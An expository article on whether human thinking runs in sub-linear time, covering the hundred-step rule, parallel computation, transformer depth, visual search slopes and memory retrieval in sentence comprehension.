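# Does human thinking run in sub-linear time, and does that mean general intelligence needs new algorithms?

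## The claim, and what counts as sub-linear time

People name a picture or follow a short sentence in about half a second. Neurons take several milliseconds each to respond, so there is time for only about a hundred neural operations in sequence. This observation is called the hundred-step rule. Since the early 1980s, researchers in cognitive science and artificial intelligence (AI) have argued from it that the brain cannot work the way an ordinary computer program does. Some go further and hold that machines will need fundamentally different algorithms to reach general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform the wide range of mental tasks that people can. An algorithm here means any step-by-step method for getting from an input to an answer, whether a chip or a brain carries it out.

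People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) starts from this finding and puts the basic computing speed of a neuron at a few milliseconds. If each step takes 5 milliseconds, half a second allows 100 steps. The paper adds that the best AI programs for these tasks were much less general than people and needed millions of steps.

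The figure of 100 steps is approximate. *Rapid Visual Categorization is not Guided by Early Salience-Based Selection* (2019), a study of models of visual attention, traces the reasoning to a 1982 article by Feldman and Dana Ballard, with a step of perhaps 10 milliseconds, long enough for a neuron to combine its inputs and pass the result on. At that rate, half a second allows 50 steps. People can recognise a familiar face on a blank background in only 150 milliseconds, enough time for about 15 to 30 steps, according to *Searching for memories, Sudoku, implicit check-bits* (2006). These differences don't weaken the argument much, because a program that needs a million steps in a row would still take far too long if the limit were two or even ten times higher.

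Feldman (1986) had already drawn the main consequence for theories of the mind in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*. In a conventional computer, a central processor works through instructions one at a time, fetching what it needs from a memory that otherwise sits idle. Such a machine built from neurons would be too slow by many orders of magnitude, so the brain must have very many neurons working at once, with its knowledge stored in the connections between them. The timing is good evidence for this conclusion about how the brain is organised.

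Some authors make stronger claims. Rinkus (2018), in *Sparse distributed representation, hierarchy, critical periods, metaplasticity*, lists among the hallmarks of human intelligence that the time to learn a new item, and the time to retrieve the best match from memory, stay constant throughout life. On this view, any artificial general intelligence should have the same property. Perlovsky (2010), in *Free Will and Advances in Cognitive Science*, argued that all existing approaches, including neural networks, had run into calculations that need more operations than there are elementary interactions in the universe. Perlovsky concluded that the mind must use a different type of logic, in which vague mental representations become crisp. The claim about neural networks has not held up well, since Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, credits the machine vision, language and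 reasoning of the past decade to scaling up neural networks.

"Sub-linear" is a later, loose label for these arguments. Feldman and colleagues counted time steps, and Rinkus writes of constant or fixed time. The word has an exact meaning in computer science, and the hundred-step rule alone does not show that thinking is sub-linear in that sense.

### Neurons and artificial neural networks

A neuron receives signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses. Some signals push it towards firing and others hold it back. When the combined push is strong enough, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along its output fibre to other neurons. Feldman assumed roughly 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 10<sup>4</sup> connections each. He estimated that a neuron firing at 100 spikes per second conveys only about five bits, enough to specify one letter of the alphabet. No single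 neuron can send a complex message, so most of the content must be in the pattern and strength of the connections between neurons.

Artificial neural networks keep this outline but leave out most of the biology. Each unit in a network has a number for its level of activity, and each link between units has a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming activity by the link's weight, adds the products, applies a simple non-linear rule (for instance, "output zero unless the sum passes a threshold") and sends the result onward. In many networks, the units are in layers. All the units in a layer can compute at once, but only after the previous layer has finished. Training adjusts the weights, usually using examples, until the outputs are good.

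Feldman and colleagues show how such a network can reach a decision without going through the possibilities one by one. Their example is the Necker cube, a line drawing that viewers see as a cube in one of two orientations. The network has 26 units and 138 links. Some units represent the orientation of a corner, others represent the relation between a pair of corners, and two represent the rival readings of the whole figure. Compatible units excite one another, and rival units inhibit one another. Activity spreads until every unit for one reading is at its maximum and every unit for the other is at its minimum, so all the local decisions flip together. In people, the flip takes less than a second.

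The same mechanism can choose between the meanings of a word. In "Bob threw a ball", the units for propelling and for a sphere strengthen each other and become the most active. Adding "for charity" sends activity to the unit for a dance, which weakens the unit for a sphere. "Propel" then lacks a suitable object, and the network settles on the reading in which Bob hosted a dance. Feldman and colleagues offered such networks as candidates for what a brain might do within its hundred steps, and as a way of using a great deal of hardware at once.

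### Three claims about speed

"The brain is fast" can mean three things. The first is that a response takes few serial steps, which are operations that must happen one after another, however many others run in parallel. Computer scientists call the number of serial steps the depth of a computation. The second is that response time grows more slowly than the size of the problem. The third is that the brain does little total work, counting every operation, including those that run at the same time. People who argue from the speed of thought to new algorithms often switch between these meanings. Only the third would by itself show that the brain has a more efficient algorithm, because parallel hardware can achieve the first two without reducing the total number of operations.

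The hundred-step rule concerns serial steps. It has no bearing on growth until someone varies the size of the problem, which requires defining that size. *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact* (2025) describes complexity theory as analysing the time, memory and other resources that a problem requires as functions of input size. Input size, usually written n, is the number of items the problem contains. For a list of numbers, n is the length of the list. For naming a picture, n could be the number of objects in the picture, the number of names the viewer knows, or the number of nerve fibres coming from the eye. The number of fibres stays at about a million per eye, so that definition leaves no growth to measure. If n is the number of known names, the question is whether a large vocabulary makes people slower. Varying the number of objects in the picture would be a different experiment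 and could well give a different answer.

Sub-linear time grows more slowly than n, the number of items, so time divided by n shrinks towards zero as n gets larger. Constant time, logarithmic time and time proportional to the square root of n are all sub-linear. Logarithmic time grows by the same fixed amount each time n doubles. The base-2 logarithm of a thousand is about 10, of a million about 20, and of a billion about 30. The square root of a million is 1,000. Linear time grows in proportion to n, and quadratic time grows in proportion to n², which is a million million when n is a million.

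These definitions ignore constants, which makes human data easy to misread. Suppose a person needs 500 milliseconds to see a display and press a button, plus 20 milliseconds for each item in it. Five items take 600 milliseconds and ten items take 700. Doubling the number of items raises the time by only 17 per cent, which looks sub-linear, but the growth is exactly linear because every item adds the same 20 milliseconds. The increase looks small because the fixed 500 milliseconds makes up most of both totals. The test is whether each further item adds as much time as the one before, or less and less.

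Total work is harder to measure. *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact* describes an algorithm as a white box, since people designed it and can inspect it, and human problem solving as a black box that experimenters can probe only indirectly. Timing a person solving a problem doesn't reveal the number of operations involved. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) re-examines the popular claim that natural intelligence is more efficient than digital electronics. That claim concerns resources used rather than response time, so it needs different evidence, such as energy measurements.

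There is a further difficulty in the phrase "hard problems". Blakemore (1998), in *What Questions Are You Asking Yourself?*, observed that people see and understand speech without effort although these tasks are computationally extremely difficult, and do badly at puzzles and mathematics, which are computationally easy. Many researchers share the intuition. But intuitions of this sort can be wrong. *Computational Complexity of Segmentation* (2022) took up one assumed burden on the mind, that of cutting a continuous stream such as speech or action into meaningful pieces. It stated the problem formally, analysed the size of the search space and the computational hardness, and ended with a warning that such properties are generally not intuitive. Before anyone can credit the brain with a fast solution to a hard problem, then, somebody has to state the problem exactly and show that it is hard.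 (Some puzzles do have a formal standing of this kind, as NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a method that always finds the exact answer in time polynomial in n.)

### Serial steps and total work

Suppose we want to find the largest of 1,000,000 unsorted numbers. A single processor can go down the list and compare each new number with the largest so far, which takes 999,999 comparisons. No method that works by comparing pairs can use fewer, because each comparison eliminates at most one number and 999,999 must be eliminated.

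Many processors can run the search as a knockout tournament. In the first round, they make 500,000 comparisons at the same time, and 500,000 numbers remain. The next round leaves 250,000, the next 125,000, and so on. Since 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576, 20 rounds are enough, though the total is still 999,999 comparisons.

The tournament therefore takes 20 serial steps, while the lone processor takes 999,999. The tournament's time is logarithmic, because doubling the list to 2,000,000 numbers would add only one round. Both methods do the same total work, but an observer who timed them from outside would find the tournament fifty thousand times faster and might well suspect a cleverer method.

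Real machines do not have half a million processors to spare for every list. Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974), proved a bound on the cost of having fewer. If a computation takes t serial steps with unlimited processors, and q operations altogether, then p processors can finish it in time

t + (q − t)/p.

To prove this, let s<sub>i</sub> be the number of operations in step i. With p processors, the step takes s<sub>i</sub>/p units of time, rounded up to a whole number, and the rounding adds at most (p − 1)/p of a unit. Summing over all t steps gives at most q/p + t(p − 1)/p, which is the same expression. A slightly looser version that is easier to remember is that time is at most total work divided by the number of processors, plus depth.

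With 1,000 processors, the search for the largest number takes at most 20 + 999,979/1,000, or about 1,020 steps. It cannot take fewer than 1,000, which is the work divided by the number of processors. For example, each processor can search 1,000 numbers alone, which takes 999 comparisons, and a ten-round tournament among the winners then brings the total to 1,009 steps.

If the list doubles to 2,000,000 while the processors stay at 1,000, the bound rises to about 2,021 steps, so time again grows in proportion to n. The tournament's time grows logarithmically only while there are enough processors for the numbers. A brain has a roughly fixed number of neurons, so it faces the same limit. Its response times could be nearly flat over small inputs and grow linearly over large ones, with no change of algorithm. Feldman and colleagues used the size limit to exclude some theories of vision. Each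 eye supplies more than 10<sup>6</sup> inputs, so a method that needed a separate unit for every pair of points on the retina would need around 10<sup>12</sup> units, ten times as many as there are neurons.

Brent's bound leaves out the time spent fetching data and communicating between processors, which can be considerable in large machines. The brain needs time for these too, although Feldman and Ballard's 10-millisecond step already includes the time a neuron takes to transmit its result.

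The famous contrast between the brain's hundred steps and the millions in the AI programs of 1987 compares depth with total work. On a computer with one processor, the number of serial steps equals the total work, so the programs' millions of steps were total work. A fair comparison would need the brain's total work in half a second. The timing gives only an upper limit of 10<sup>13</sup> updates, from 10<sup>11</sup> neurons taking 100 steps each. Most neurons are quiet at any given moment, so the true figure is lower and harder to estimate, but nothing in the hundred-step rule suggests that it is below a few million.

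The steps also differ in size. A neuron with 10<sup>4</sup> connections can combine thousands of inputs in one step, where a simple processor would need thousands of multiplications and additions. But Feldman and colleagues noted that electronic switches are a million times faster than neural ones, so a chip can carry out a chain of a million switching operations in about the time a single neuron takes to respond.

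### Sub-linear time on a single processor

Without parallel hardware, a processor needs at least n steps to read n items. It can finish in sub-linear time only if it skips part of the input or uses an index built earlier.

A processor that skips numbers can't reliably find the largest one on a list, because any number it leaves unread might be the largest. Skipping works well when an approximate answer is enough. To estimate what share of the numbers exceeds 500, a processor can draw 1,000 of them at random, and its estimate will usually be within about three percentage points of the true share, whether the list holds a million numbers or a billion. Many heuristics similarly save time by giving an answer that is usually good but not guaranteed to be the best.

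Binary search is the standard example of using an index. If the million numbers are already in order, a processor can start its search at the middle one. If that number is too large, the target can only be in the lower half, so the search continues there in the same way. Each comparison halves what remains, so a million numbers take at most 20 comparisons and two million take at most 21. The total work itself is logarithmic, and the search needs only one processor.

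| Method | Processors | Time for n = 1,000,000 | Time for n = 2,000,000 | Total work for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest number, one at a time | 1 | 999,999 | 1,999,999 | 999,999 |
| Largest number, tournament | n/2 | 20 | 21 | 999,999 |
| Largest number, tournament | 1,000 | at most 1,020 | at most 2,021 | 999,999 |
| Binary search in a sorted list | 1 | at most 20 | at most 21 | at most 20 |

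The table gives time and work in comparisons, but its last row omits the work of sorting the list. Sorting a million numbers by comparison takes roughly 20 million comparisons, while searching an unsorted list of that size takes half a million on average. Sorting first therefore saves work only if the list will be searched more than about forty times.

Human learning raises the same question of what to include. An adult who recognises a word at once has spent years acquiring the vocabulary and connections that make this possible. If those years count as preparation, fast recognition resembles a look-up in a sorted list, and its speed is no more mysterious than that of binary search. The memory model in Rinkus's paper, a network called Sparsey, is meant to do better than logarithmic time. For a network of a given size, it finds the closest stored item in a number of steps that stays constant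 as more items are added, without comparing the query to each of them. However, its capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights, so storing twice as many items takes a network about twice as large.

Machines prepare in advance too. *Less is More* (2025) points out that language models appear very fast because they use heavy parallel processing, and that their training can last for weeks. A comparison that counts only the machine's training or only the person's childhood favors the side whose preparation it leaves out.

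### Transformers

Most of those language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention compares each token with the earlier ones and draws in information from the most relevant ones. Other units then process each token separately and pass the result to the next layer.

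A given transformer has a fixed number of layers and can process all n tokens of a text in parallel. If a layer counts as one step, as a neuron does in the hundred-step rule, the number of serial steps does not grow with n. The total work does grow, because each layer compares every pair of tokens. A text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, and a text of 2,000 tokens has 1,999,000, about four times as many. With enough processors, a transformer can therefore read a text in time that hardly rises with its length, while the work of comparison grows quadratically. It would pass the test that Feldman and colleagues set for models of the brain's speed, even though its algorithm is inefficient.

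When writing, however, a transformer normally produces one token at a time. Each new token depends on those before it, so the model must finish one pass through all its layers before it can start the next. An answer of n tokens therefore takes n passes in series. Extra processors can shorten each pass, but they can't run the passes at the same time.

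## How the time to recognise and find things grows with the scene

To measure how human time grows in vision, experimenters show people displays with different numbers of items and compare how long they take. The standard task is visual search. A person looks for a target, such as a red bar, among other items called distractors, and presses one key if the target is there and another if it is missing. The experimenter plots response time against n, the number of items on the display. Often the points lie close to a straight line:

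response time = a + b × n.

The intercept a is the time taken by everything that happens once per trial, such as pressing the key. The slope b is the extra time for each additional item, so growth is sub-linear only if b is zero or shrinks as items are added.

The best-known evidence for the speed of human vision comes from experiments with only one or two pictures on the screen, which can't show how the time taken grows with the number of items.

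### Recognising a single picture

In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) showed participants photographs they had never seen before, each for 20 milliseconds, and asked them to respond only if a photograph contained an animal. They were right about 94 per cent of the time, with a typical response time of 445 milliseconds. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a difference in brain activity between photographs with and without an animal, starting roughly 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Thorpe and colleagues concluded that the visual processing takes less than 150 milliseconds. Much of the remaining time was presumably spent completing the decision and moving the hand.

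Eyes can respond sooner than hands. In *Ultra-rapid object detection with saccadic eye movements*, Kirchner and Thorpe (2006) flashed two photographs side by side and asked 15 people to look towards the one with an animal. They looked the right way on 90.1 per cent of trials, with a median time of 228 milliseconds. To find the fastest reliable responses, the researchers sorted the eye movements into 10-millisecond bins. The first bin in which correct movements significantly outnumbered errors was at 120 milliseconds. Preparing an eye movement takes 20 to 25 milliseconds, which leaves about 95 to 100 milliseconds for a first pass through the visual system.

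Eight of the participants also did a simpler task, in which they looked towards a single picture as soon as it appeared on either side. Kirchner and Thorpe compared each person's fastest reliable times in the two tasks and found that choosing the picture with the animal took only 47.5 milliseconds longer on average. The time measured for the same judgement therefore depends on which steps are included.

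| Measure for the animal task | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Average hand response | about 450 ms | Seeing, deciding and moving the hand |
| Fastest hand responses | about 250 ms | The same, on the quickest trials |
| Scalp signals diverge | about 150 ms | Seeing, up to the first measurable difference |
| Fastest reliable eye movement | 120 ms | Seeing, plus 20–25 ms to prepare the movement |
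| Extra time over looking at any picture | 47.5 ms | Only what the choice adds to the simpler task |

Experiments with a mask, a second image that interrupts the processing of the first, give an even shorter time. *The time course of visual processing* reports that accuracy on the animal task stops improving once the mask follows the picture by about 40 to 60 milliseconds. Each stage of the visual system needs roughly that long to work on the picture before the mask disturbs it. The answer takes longer because the signal still has to pass through the later stages.

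At 5 to 10 milliseconds per neuron, 100 milliseconds leaves time for 10 to 20 serial steps, far fewer than the hundred-step rule allows. But the quickest responses are also less accurate. At their fastest reliable times, participants in the eye-movement experiment were right 85.9 per cent of the time. Over the whole experiment, the person with the shortest median time, 159 milliseconds, was right 86.6 per cent of the time, while the person with the longest, 301 milliseconds, was right 98.7 per cent of the time. Quoting the first person's speed with the second person's accuracy would describe a performance that no participant achieved.

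The task is also easier than naming what is in the picture, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) lists object recognition at 30 to 50 bits per second over half a second, or 15 to 25 bits per object. That is equivalent to choosing among roughly 30 thousand to 30 million equally likely possibilities.

These experiments give strong evidence that a few serial steps are enough for a coarse judgement about a picture, but very little evidence about how the time grows with the scene. Kirchner and Thorpe cite an earlier finding that people judge two pictures as quickly as one. That finding is consistent with constant time, but also with a rise too slow to detect between one and two pictures, or with a limit on simultaneous judgements that sets in at three.

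### Finding one item among many

In visual search, the time each extra item adds varies widely with the task. *Guided Search 6.0* (Wolfe, 2021), a review and model of visual search, gives typical results for displays of up to 18 items. When the target differs from everything else in one obvious feature, each extra item adds about 1 millisecond, and the target seems to pop out. When people look for a digital 2 among digital 5s, each extra item adds 43 milliseconds if the target is present and 95 if it is absent.

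When a display grows from 6 items to 18, the pop-out search takes 12 × 1 = 12 milliseconds longer, too little for anyone to notice. Finding the 2 takes 12 × 43 = 516 milliseconds longer, and deciding that there is no 2 takes 12 × 95 = 1,140 milliseconds longer. Search time for the same visual system can therefore be nearly constant or clearly linear in the number of items, depending on the task.

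The two slopes for the digits are about what we would expect if people checked items one at a time and stopped at the target. They would then check (n + 1)/2 items on average when the target is present and all n when it is absent, so the second slope should be twice the first. It is a little more than twice, at 95 compared with 43.

*A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) set out the influential theory that the visual system registers simple features such as colour and orientation everywhere at once, but that joining them into an object requires attention to one item at a time. If so, the time to find a red bar among green bars should stay flat as bars are added. The time to find a red vertical bar among red horizontal and green vertical ones should grow linearly, because only the combination of features, or conjunction, identifies the target. In an early experiment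 with coloured shapes, conjunction search times fitted a scan of about 60 milliseconds per item, and a straight line accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation due to display size.

Later results broke down the sharp division. Conjunction slopes vary widely. *Scene memory and spatial inhibition in visual search* reports 34 milliseconds per item, and *Impact of active and latent concerns about COVID-19 on attention* reports 81.9, against 6.5 for a single feature in the same study. Wolfe explains the range by guidance. Suppose the digital 2 is always purple and half the items are purple. People can ignore the rest, which halves the slope. If only one item is purple, attention goes straight to it and the slope falls to about zero, although recognising a digit is no easier. Search time can therefore stay flat because people know where to look. Partial guidance reduces the time per item,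 but search time still grows linearly with the number of items.

Wolfe argues that the slope reflects the time between selecting one item and the next, not the time needed to recognise an item. Slopes in many tasks imply that attention selects about 20 items a second, or one every 50 milliseconds, while recognising an object takes at least 150 milliseconds. Several items must therefore be in progress together, like cars in a carwash that enter one at a time. If each item took 300 milliseconds and a new one entered every 50, six would be in progress at once, and each further item would still add 50 milliseconds. Brent's bound describes the same pattern for a fixed number of processors.

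### Logarithmic search

Even pop-out search is not perfectly flat. Buetti, Cronin and colleagues (2016), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Parallel Visual Processing in Human Vision*, found that when people look for a specific target that stands out clearly, response times rise with the logarithm of the number of items:

response time = a + D × ln n.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by about 0.69 whenever n doubles, and D sets the steepness of the curve. Suppose D is 30 milliseconds. Going from 4 items to 8 adds about 21 milliseconds, and so does going from 16 to 32, so the added time per item falls from about 5 milliseconds to 1.3. An experimenter who tested only displays of 4 and 8 items might draw a straight line through the results and predict that going from 8 items to 32 would add 125 milliseconds, when it would actually add about 42.

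In the proposed mechanism, the visual system compares every item with the target at the same time and collects noisy evidence of a difference. It rejects an item once the evidence reaches a threshold. Some rejections take longer than others by chance, and this stage lasts until the slowest one finishes. With more items, an unusually slow rejection becomes more likely.

A simplified version shows where the logarithm comes from. Let the rejection times be independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean τ, so that an item still in the race is equally likely to drop out at any moment. With n items left, the average wait for the first rejection is τ/n. The next wait averages τ/(n − 1), and the last item alone takes τ. The average total is

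τ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n),

which is close to τ × (ln n + 0.58) when n is large. Real rejection times need not follow this distribution, but other models in which noisy evidence accumulates also give logarithmic curves.

The theory also predicts how steep the curve is. *Predicting how color and shape combine in the human visual system* gives the steepness as D = θ/C, where C is the contrast between target and distractors and θ is a constant, so halving the contrast doubles D. A red target among orange items therefore gives a steeper curve than a red target among blue ones, as *Predicting how surface texture and shape combine in the human visual system* describes. A rival explanation for the curves is that larger displays put more items at the edge of vision or too close together. *Parallel, exhaustive processing underlies logarithmic search functions* addressed this by enlarging the outer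 items and minimising crowding, and its title attributes the curves to parallel processing of every item.

Logarithmic search is the clearest case of sub-linear time in human vision. Like the knockout tournament, it reduces the time taken but not the total work, because the visual system still compares every item with the target.

### How errors and display design can distort a slope

Search time can seem not to grow with the number of items because people give up. Suppose someone checks one item every 50 milliseconds and always stops after ten. On a display of 10 items, this person finds every target, after an average of 5.5 items or 275 milliseconds. On a display of 20, the target is among the first ten only half the time. The average time for correct responses is still 275 milliseconds, but the person now misses half the targets. Real searchers adjust their stopping point more gradually.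 In Wolfe's model, they quit sooner after correctly reporting that a target is absent and later after missing one.

The effect of adding items also depends on how people are asked to respond. In *Reconsidering Visual Search*, Kristjánsson (2015) showed eight people the same sorts of display, with 10 to 32 items, under different instructions. In one search with discs and rings, more items made people slower when they had to press a key whether or not they saw a target, but faster when they responded only if they saw one. Kristjánsson concluded that the slope of response time against number of items is an ambiguous measure of attention.

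In a reply, *Visual Search Revived*, Wolfe (2016) pointed out that errors rose more steeply with display size in the version with the negative slope, and that people who make more errors tend to answer faster. Dense displays can also make a target stand out more from its neighbours. Kristjánsson had judged the error rates far too low to explain the difference. Either way, a difference of a few milliseconds per item is weak evidence about how the search works, although a contrast as large as 1 against 95 is much harder to explain away.

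Pashler (1987) noted that people are likely to move their eyes when searching displays of several dozen items, so the slopes for these displays may reflect the time those movements take. People make only three or four eye movements a second. In Wolfe's example of a search that requires looking directly at each item, search time rises by about 300 milliseconds per item when there is no target. A plot of search time against display size could therefore start nearly flat and turn steep once the items no longer fit in one glance.

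Keeping the display size fixed avoids these complications but cannot show how response time grows with the number of items. *Parallel or clump-wise serial?* criticises an earlier attention experiment that found signs of parallel processing but could not connect them to a slope because it did not vary the display size. Even a well-measured slope may not show whether people process items serially or in parallel, since *ATLAS* notes that both kinds of model can predict the same average times at every display size.

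### Photographs and real scenes

People can detect an animal in a photograph within 150 milliseconds, but the time they need to find the one animal photograph among many grows with the number of photographs. VanRullen, Reddy and Koch (2004), in *Visual Search and Dual Tasks Reveal Two Distinct Attentional Resources*, found that people can classify a natural scene while their attention is occupied elsewhere, yet such scenes do not pop out of an array.

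In *Do People "Pop Out"?*, Mayer, Vuong and Thornton (2015) tested a target that should be easy to find, a person. Participants searched arrays of 2, 4, 6 or 8 scenes for a person among machines or a machine among people. Eight participants saw videos and eight saw still images. Search times rose with the number of scenes in every condition, though less steeply for people than for machines. In the videos, the time before the first look at the person increased from 379 milliseconds with two scenes to 565 with eight. The groups were small, but the result agrees with that of VanRullen and colleagues.

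*Parametric Modeling of Visual Search Efficiency in Real Scenes*, however, found that the number of items within a single scene had no significant effect on search time, while the target's visible size had a strong effect. Searches still took a little over two seconds on average.

Knowledge of how scenes fit together, which also takes years to learn, helps to explain such results. A person looking for a toothbrush can find the sink first and search nearby. Wolfe describes how viewers grasp the rough layout of a scene from a glimpse of 100 milliseconds or less, which lets them rule out large areas. A kitchen may contain 200 objects, but someone looking for a kettle considers only a few of them. The search may look sub-linear in the number of objects in the kitchen, but it may well be linear in the number of plausible places for a kettle.

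### When visual search is intractable

All these people knew what they were looking for. John Tsotsos, a computer scientist who studies vision, examined in *Analyzing Vision at the Complexity Level* (1990) how much that knowledge matters. Let n now be the number of locations in an image. Each location p has a score diff(p) for how far the image departs from a target there, and a score corr(p) for how strongly it supports a match. The problem is to decide whether some set of locations meets two conditions:

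sum of diff(p) ≤ θ, and sum of corr(p) ≥ φ,

where θ and φ are fixed thresholds.

Tsotsos called a search bounded if the system knows the target and uses it to decide which locations to compare. The time for a bounded search grows linearly with the number of locations. In an unbounded search, the system cannot use the target this way, and any subset of the image might be the match. An image with n locations has 2<sup>n</sup> subsets, or about 10<sup>30</sup> for 100 locations. Tsotsos proved that unbounded search is NP-complete, which means it is NP-hard but a proposed answer is easy to check.

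The proof that unbounded search is hard shows that a fast method for it would also solve the knapsack problem, which involves choosing objects whose total weight stays under a limit while their total value reaches a goal. The number of subsets alone does not make a problem hard, since a list of n numbers also has 2<sup>n</sup> subsets and finding the largest number is easy.

However, the knapsack problem is hard only if the weights and values can be very large or very precise. If each score takes one of a few whole-number values, a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time by keeping a table of the possible totals. Neural signals are coarse, so this restriction may apply to the brain. In the formal problem, a match can also consist of locations scattered across the image, whereas the parts of an object usually lie together.

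If a match must fill a square window rather than any scattered set of locations, an image of 100 by 100 locations has 338,350 candidates, counting every size and position, instead of 2<sup>10,000</sup>. A system that examines only these windows has a manageable task, but it may miss an object with an awkward shape. Tsotsos similarly concluded that vision becomes tractable through approximation, and through attention that exploits knowledge of the task. On this account, people have no fast exact method for the intractable version of visual search and instead solve an easier problem, accepting some mistakes.

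### Harder images take longer

Even a single object can take longer to recognise if it is partly hidden, seen from an odd angle or set against a confusing background. The visual system has many backward and sideways connections, which can send a signal through the same neurons again. This recurrent processing adds serial steps without adding neurons.

Kar, Kubilius and colleagues, in *Evidence that Recurrent Circuits Are Critical to the Ventral Stream's Execution of Core Object Recognition Behavior* (2019), looked for images that need these extra steps. They picked out hundreds of images that humans and monkeys recognised better than feedforward networks did. In these networks, signals pass through each layer only once. They then recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the monkey visual system. The object's identity could be decoded from neural activity there about 30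 milliseconds later for these images than for control images that the monkeys recognised equally well. The feedforward networks predicted the later activity poorly. Much deeper networks did better, and so did shallower ones with recurrent connections.

In *Recurrence Is Required to Capture the Representational Dynamics of the Human Visual System* (2019), Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues tracked people's brain activity over the first 300 milliseconds after an image appeared. Recurrent networks matched how this activity changed across several brain regions better than feedforward networks did, even though both had the same number of parameters (the numbers adjusted in training).

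A delay of 30 milliseconds is only three to six more neural steps, so these findings are consistent with the hundred-step rule. They are evidence against the idea that vision takes the same time regardless of what the image contains. They also suggest that a deep feedforward network and a shallower recurrent one can perform much the same computation, since passing a signal through one layer several times is similar to passing it once through several layers.

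### Comparison with current vision models

Artificial vision models meet the brain's limit on serial steps fairly easily. *DINOv3* (2025), by Siméoni, Vo and colleagues at Meta, describes an image transformer with about 7 billion parameters in 40 layers. It cuts an image into patches 16 pixels square and treats them much as a language model treats tokens. An image of 256 by 256 pixels gives 256 patches. Each patch requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the whole image requires about 3.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations. A data-centre chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second could finish in 3.5 milliseconds at full speed, and perhaps 10 milliseconds in practice.

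The fair comparison is with the 100 to 150 milliseconds of human visual processing, since the 450 milliseconds for a hand response includes moving the hand. The machine is faster. Its depth is roughly comparable, at 40 layers against the 10 to 20 neural steps of a first pass in humans, though each transformer layer contains several operations in sequence.

Accuracy depends heavily on the test. With a simple classifier added on top, the largest DINOv3 model chooses the right label for about 88 per cent of photographs in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. It scores about 79 per cent on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and from unusual angles. These scores are not directly comparable with the 94 per cent that people reached on the animal task, where guessing alone would give 50 per cent.

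A model of this kind takes the same time to process an image of one object as an image of fifty if both have the same number of pixels, so its slope per object is zero. The time grows with image size, because doubling the width and height gives four times as many patches and sixteen times as many pairs of patches for the attention operation to compare.

The time taken to find something can stay constant as a scene gets more crowded while the number of errors grows. Campbell, Rane and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models Through the Lens of the Binding Problem* (2024), using models that take in images and answer in text. The leading models of that year coped well with crowded displays when a single feature set the target apart, but when only a combination of features did, their accuracy fell as the number of items rose. People given enough time avoid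 most such errors by looking from item to item. A model can similarly examine parts of an image in turn before it answers, and its time then grows with the number of parts it examines.

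## How the time to understand language grows with its length

A listener cannot fully understand a talk before the speaker finishes it. Readers set their own pace, but they take in only a few words at a glance. The time people need to fully understand a text therefore grows at least linearly with n, here the number of words. Skimming saves time only by leaving words unread, and one unread "not" can reverse the meaning of a contract. It is an open question whether each word takes constant time or takes longer as the text before it grows.

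Suppose a word takes c milliseconds by itself, plus s milliseconds for every earlier word that the reader has to search. The whole text then takes

c × n + s × n(n − 1)/2,

which is linear if s is zero and quadratic otherwise. At 250 words a minute, c is 240 milliseconds, and a novel of 100,000 words takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. If s were only 1 millisecond, the searching would add another 58 days. Readers get through the last chapter about as fast as the first, so they can't be searching the whole text at every word. They might still search the current sentence, where a few milliseconds per word would go unnoticed outside a laboratory.

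### Retrieving an earlier word

In "The book that the editor admired ripped", a reader who reaches "ripped" has to recover "book" from before the four words in between. In *Memory structures that subserve sentence comprehension*, McElree, Foraker and Dyer (2003) ran three experiments to test whether this takes longer when more words intervene. Accuracy fell as they added material, but speed did not change. They concluded that memory for a sentence is content-addressable, meaning that the reader uses "ripped" as a cue for something that can rip and retrieves the matching noun directly, without searching through the words in between.

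Ordinary response times can't establish this, because a slow answer may come from slow memory or from caution. The experiments therefore made people answer at set moments and traced how accuracy rose with time. Johns, Matsuki and Van Dyke (2015), in *Poor readers' retrieval mechanism*, repeated one of them by ear with five students. Each sentence ended in a verb that suited its subject ("The book ripped") or did not ("The book laughed"). Fifteen tones sounded, 350 milliseconds apart, and at each tone the students pressed a key to show their current judgement. The researchers fitted a curve to the results:

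d′(t) = λ × (1 − e<sup>−β(t − δ)</sup>) for times t after δ, and zero before.

Here d′ measures accuracy, with zero meaning guessing. Accuracy rises above zero at time δ, climbs at a rate set by β and levels off at λ. A word-by-word search should raise δ or lower β as the number of intervening words grows.

| Words between subject and verb | Final accuracy (d′) | Share correct, if unbiased | Accuracy leaves zero (δ) |
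|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.58 | 96% | 0.83 s |
| 4 | 2.55 | 90% | 1.22 s |
| 8 | 1.45 | 77% | 1.22 s |

The best model uses the same δ for the last two rows because giving the longest sentences their own δ did not improve the fit for any of the five students. Retrieval thus seems to take a fixed amount of time once something has pushed the subject out of mind.

The kind of phrase between a subject and its verb may matter more than the number of words. In *Focal Attention and the Timing of Memory Retrieval in Language Comprehension*, Wagers and McElree tested 17 people on sentences about a driver who fainted. Their combined measure of processing time was 1.493 seconds when "driver" was next to "fainted". Inserting "of the ambulance" barely changed it, at 1.506 seconds, but "who wrecked the ambulance" raised it to 1.574. They proposed that only the last major phrase stays active, so readers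 must retrieve anything earlier from memory. The size of the delay is uncertain. It was about 80 milliseconds in this experiment and 390 in that of Johns and colleagues, while *Cue integration during sentence comprehension* gives a typical figure of 250.

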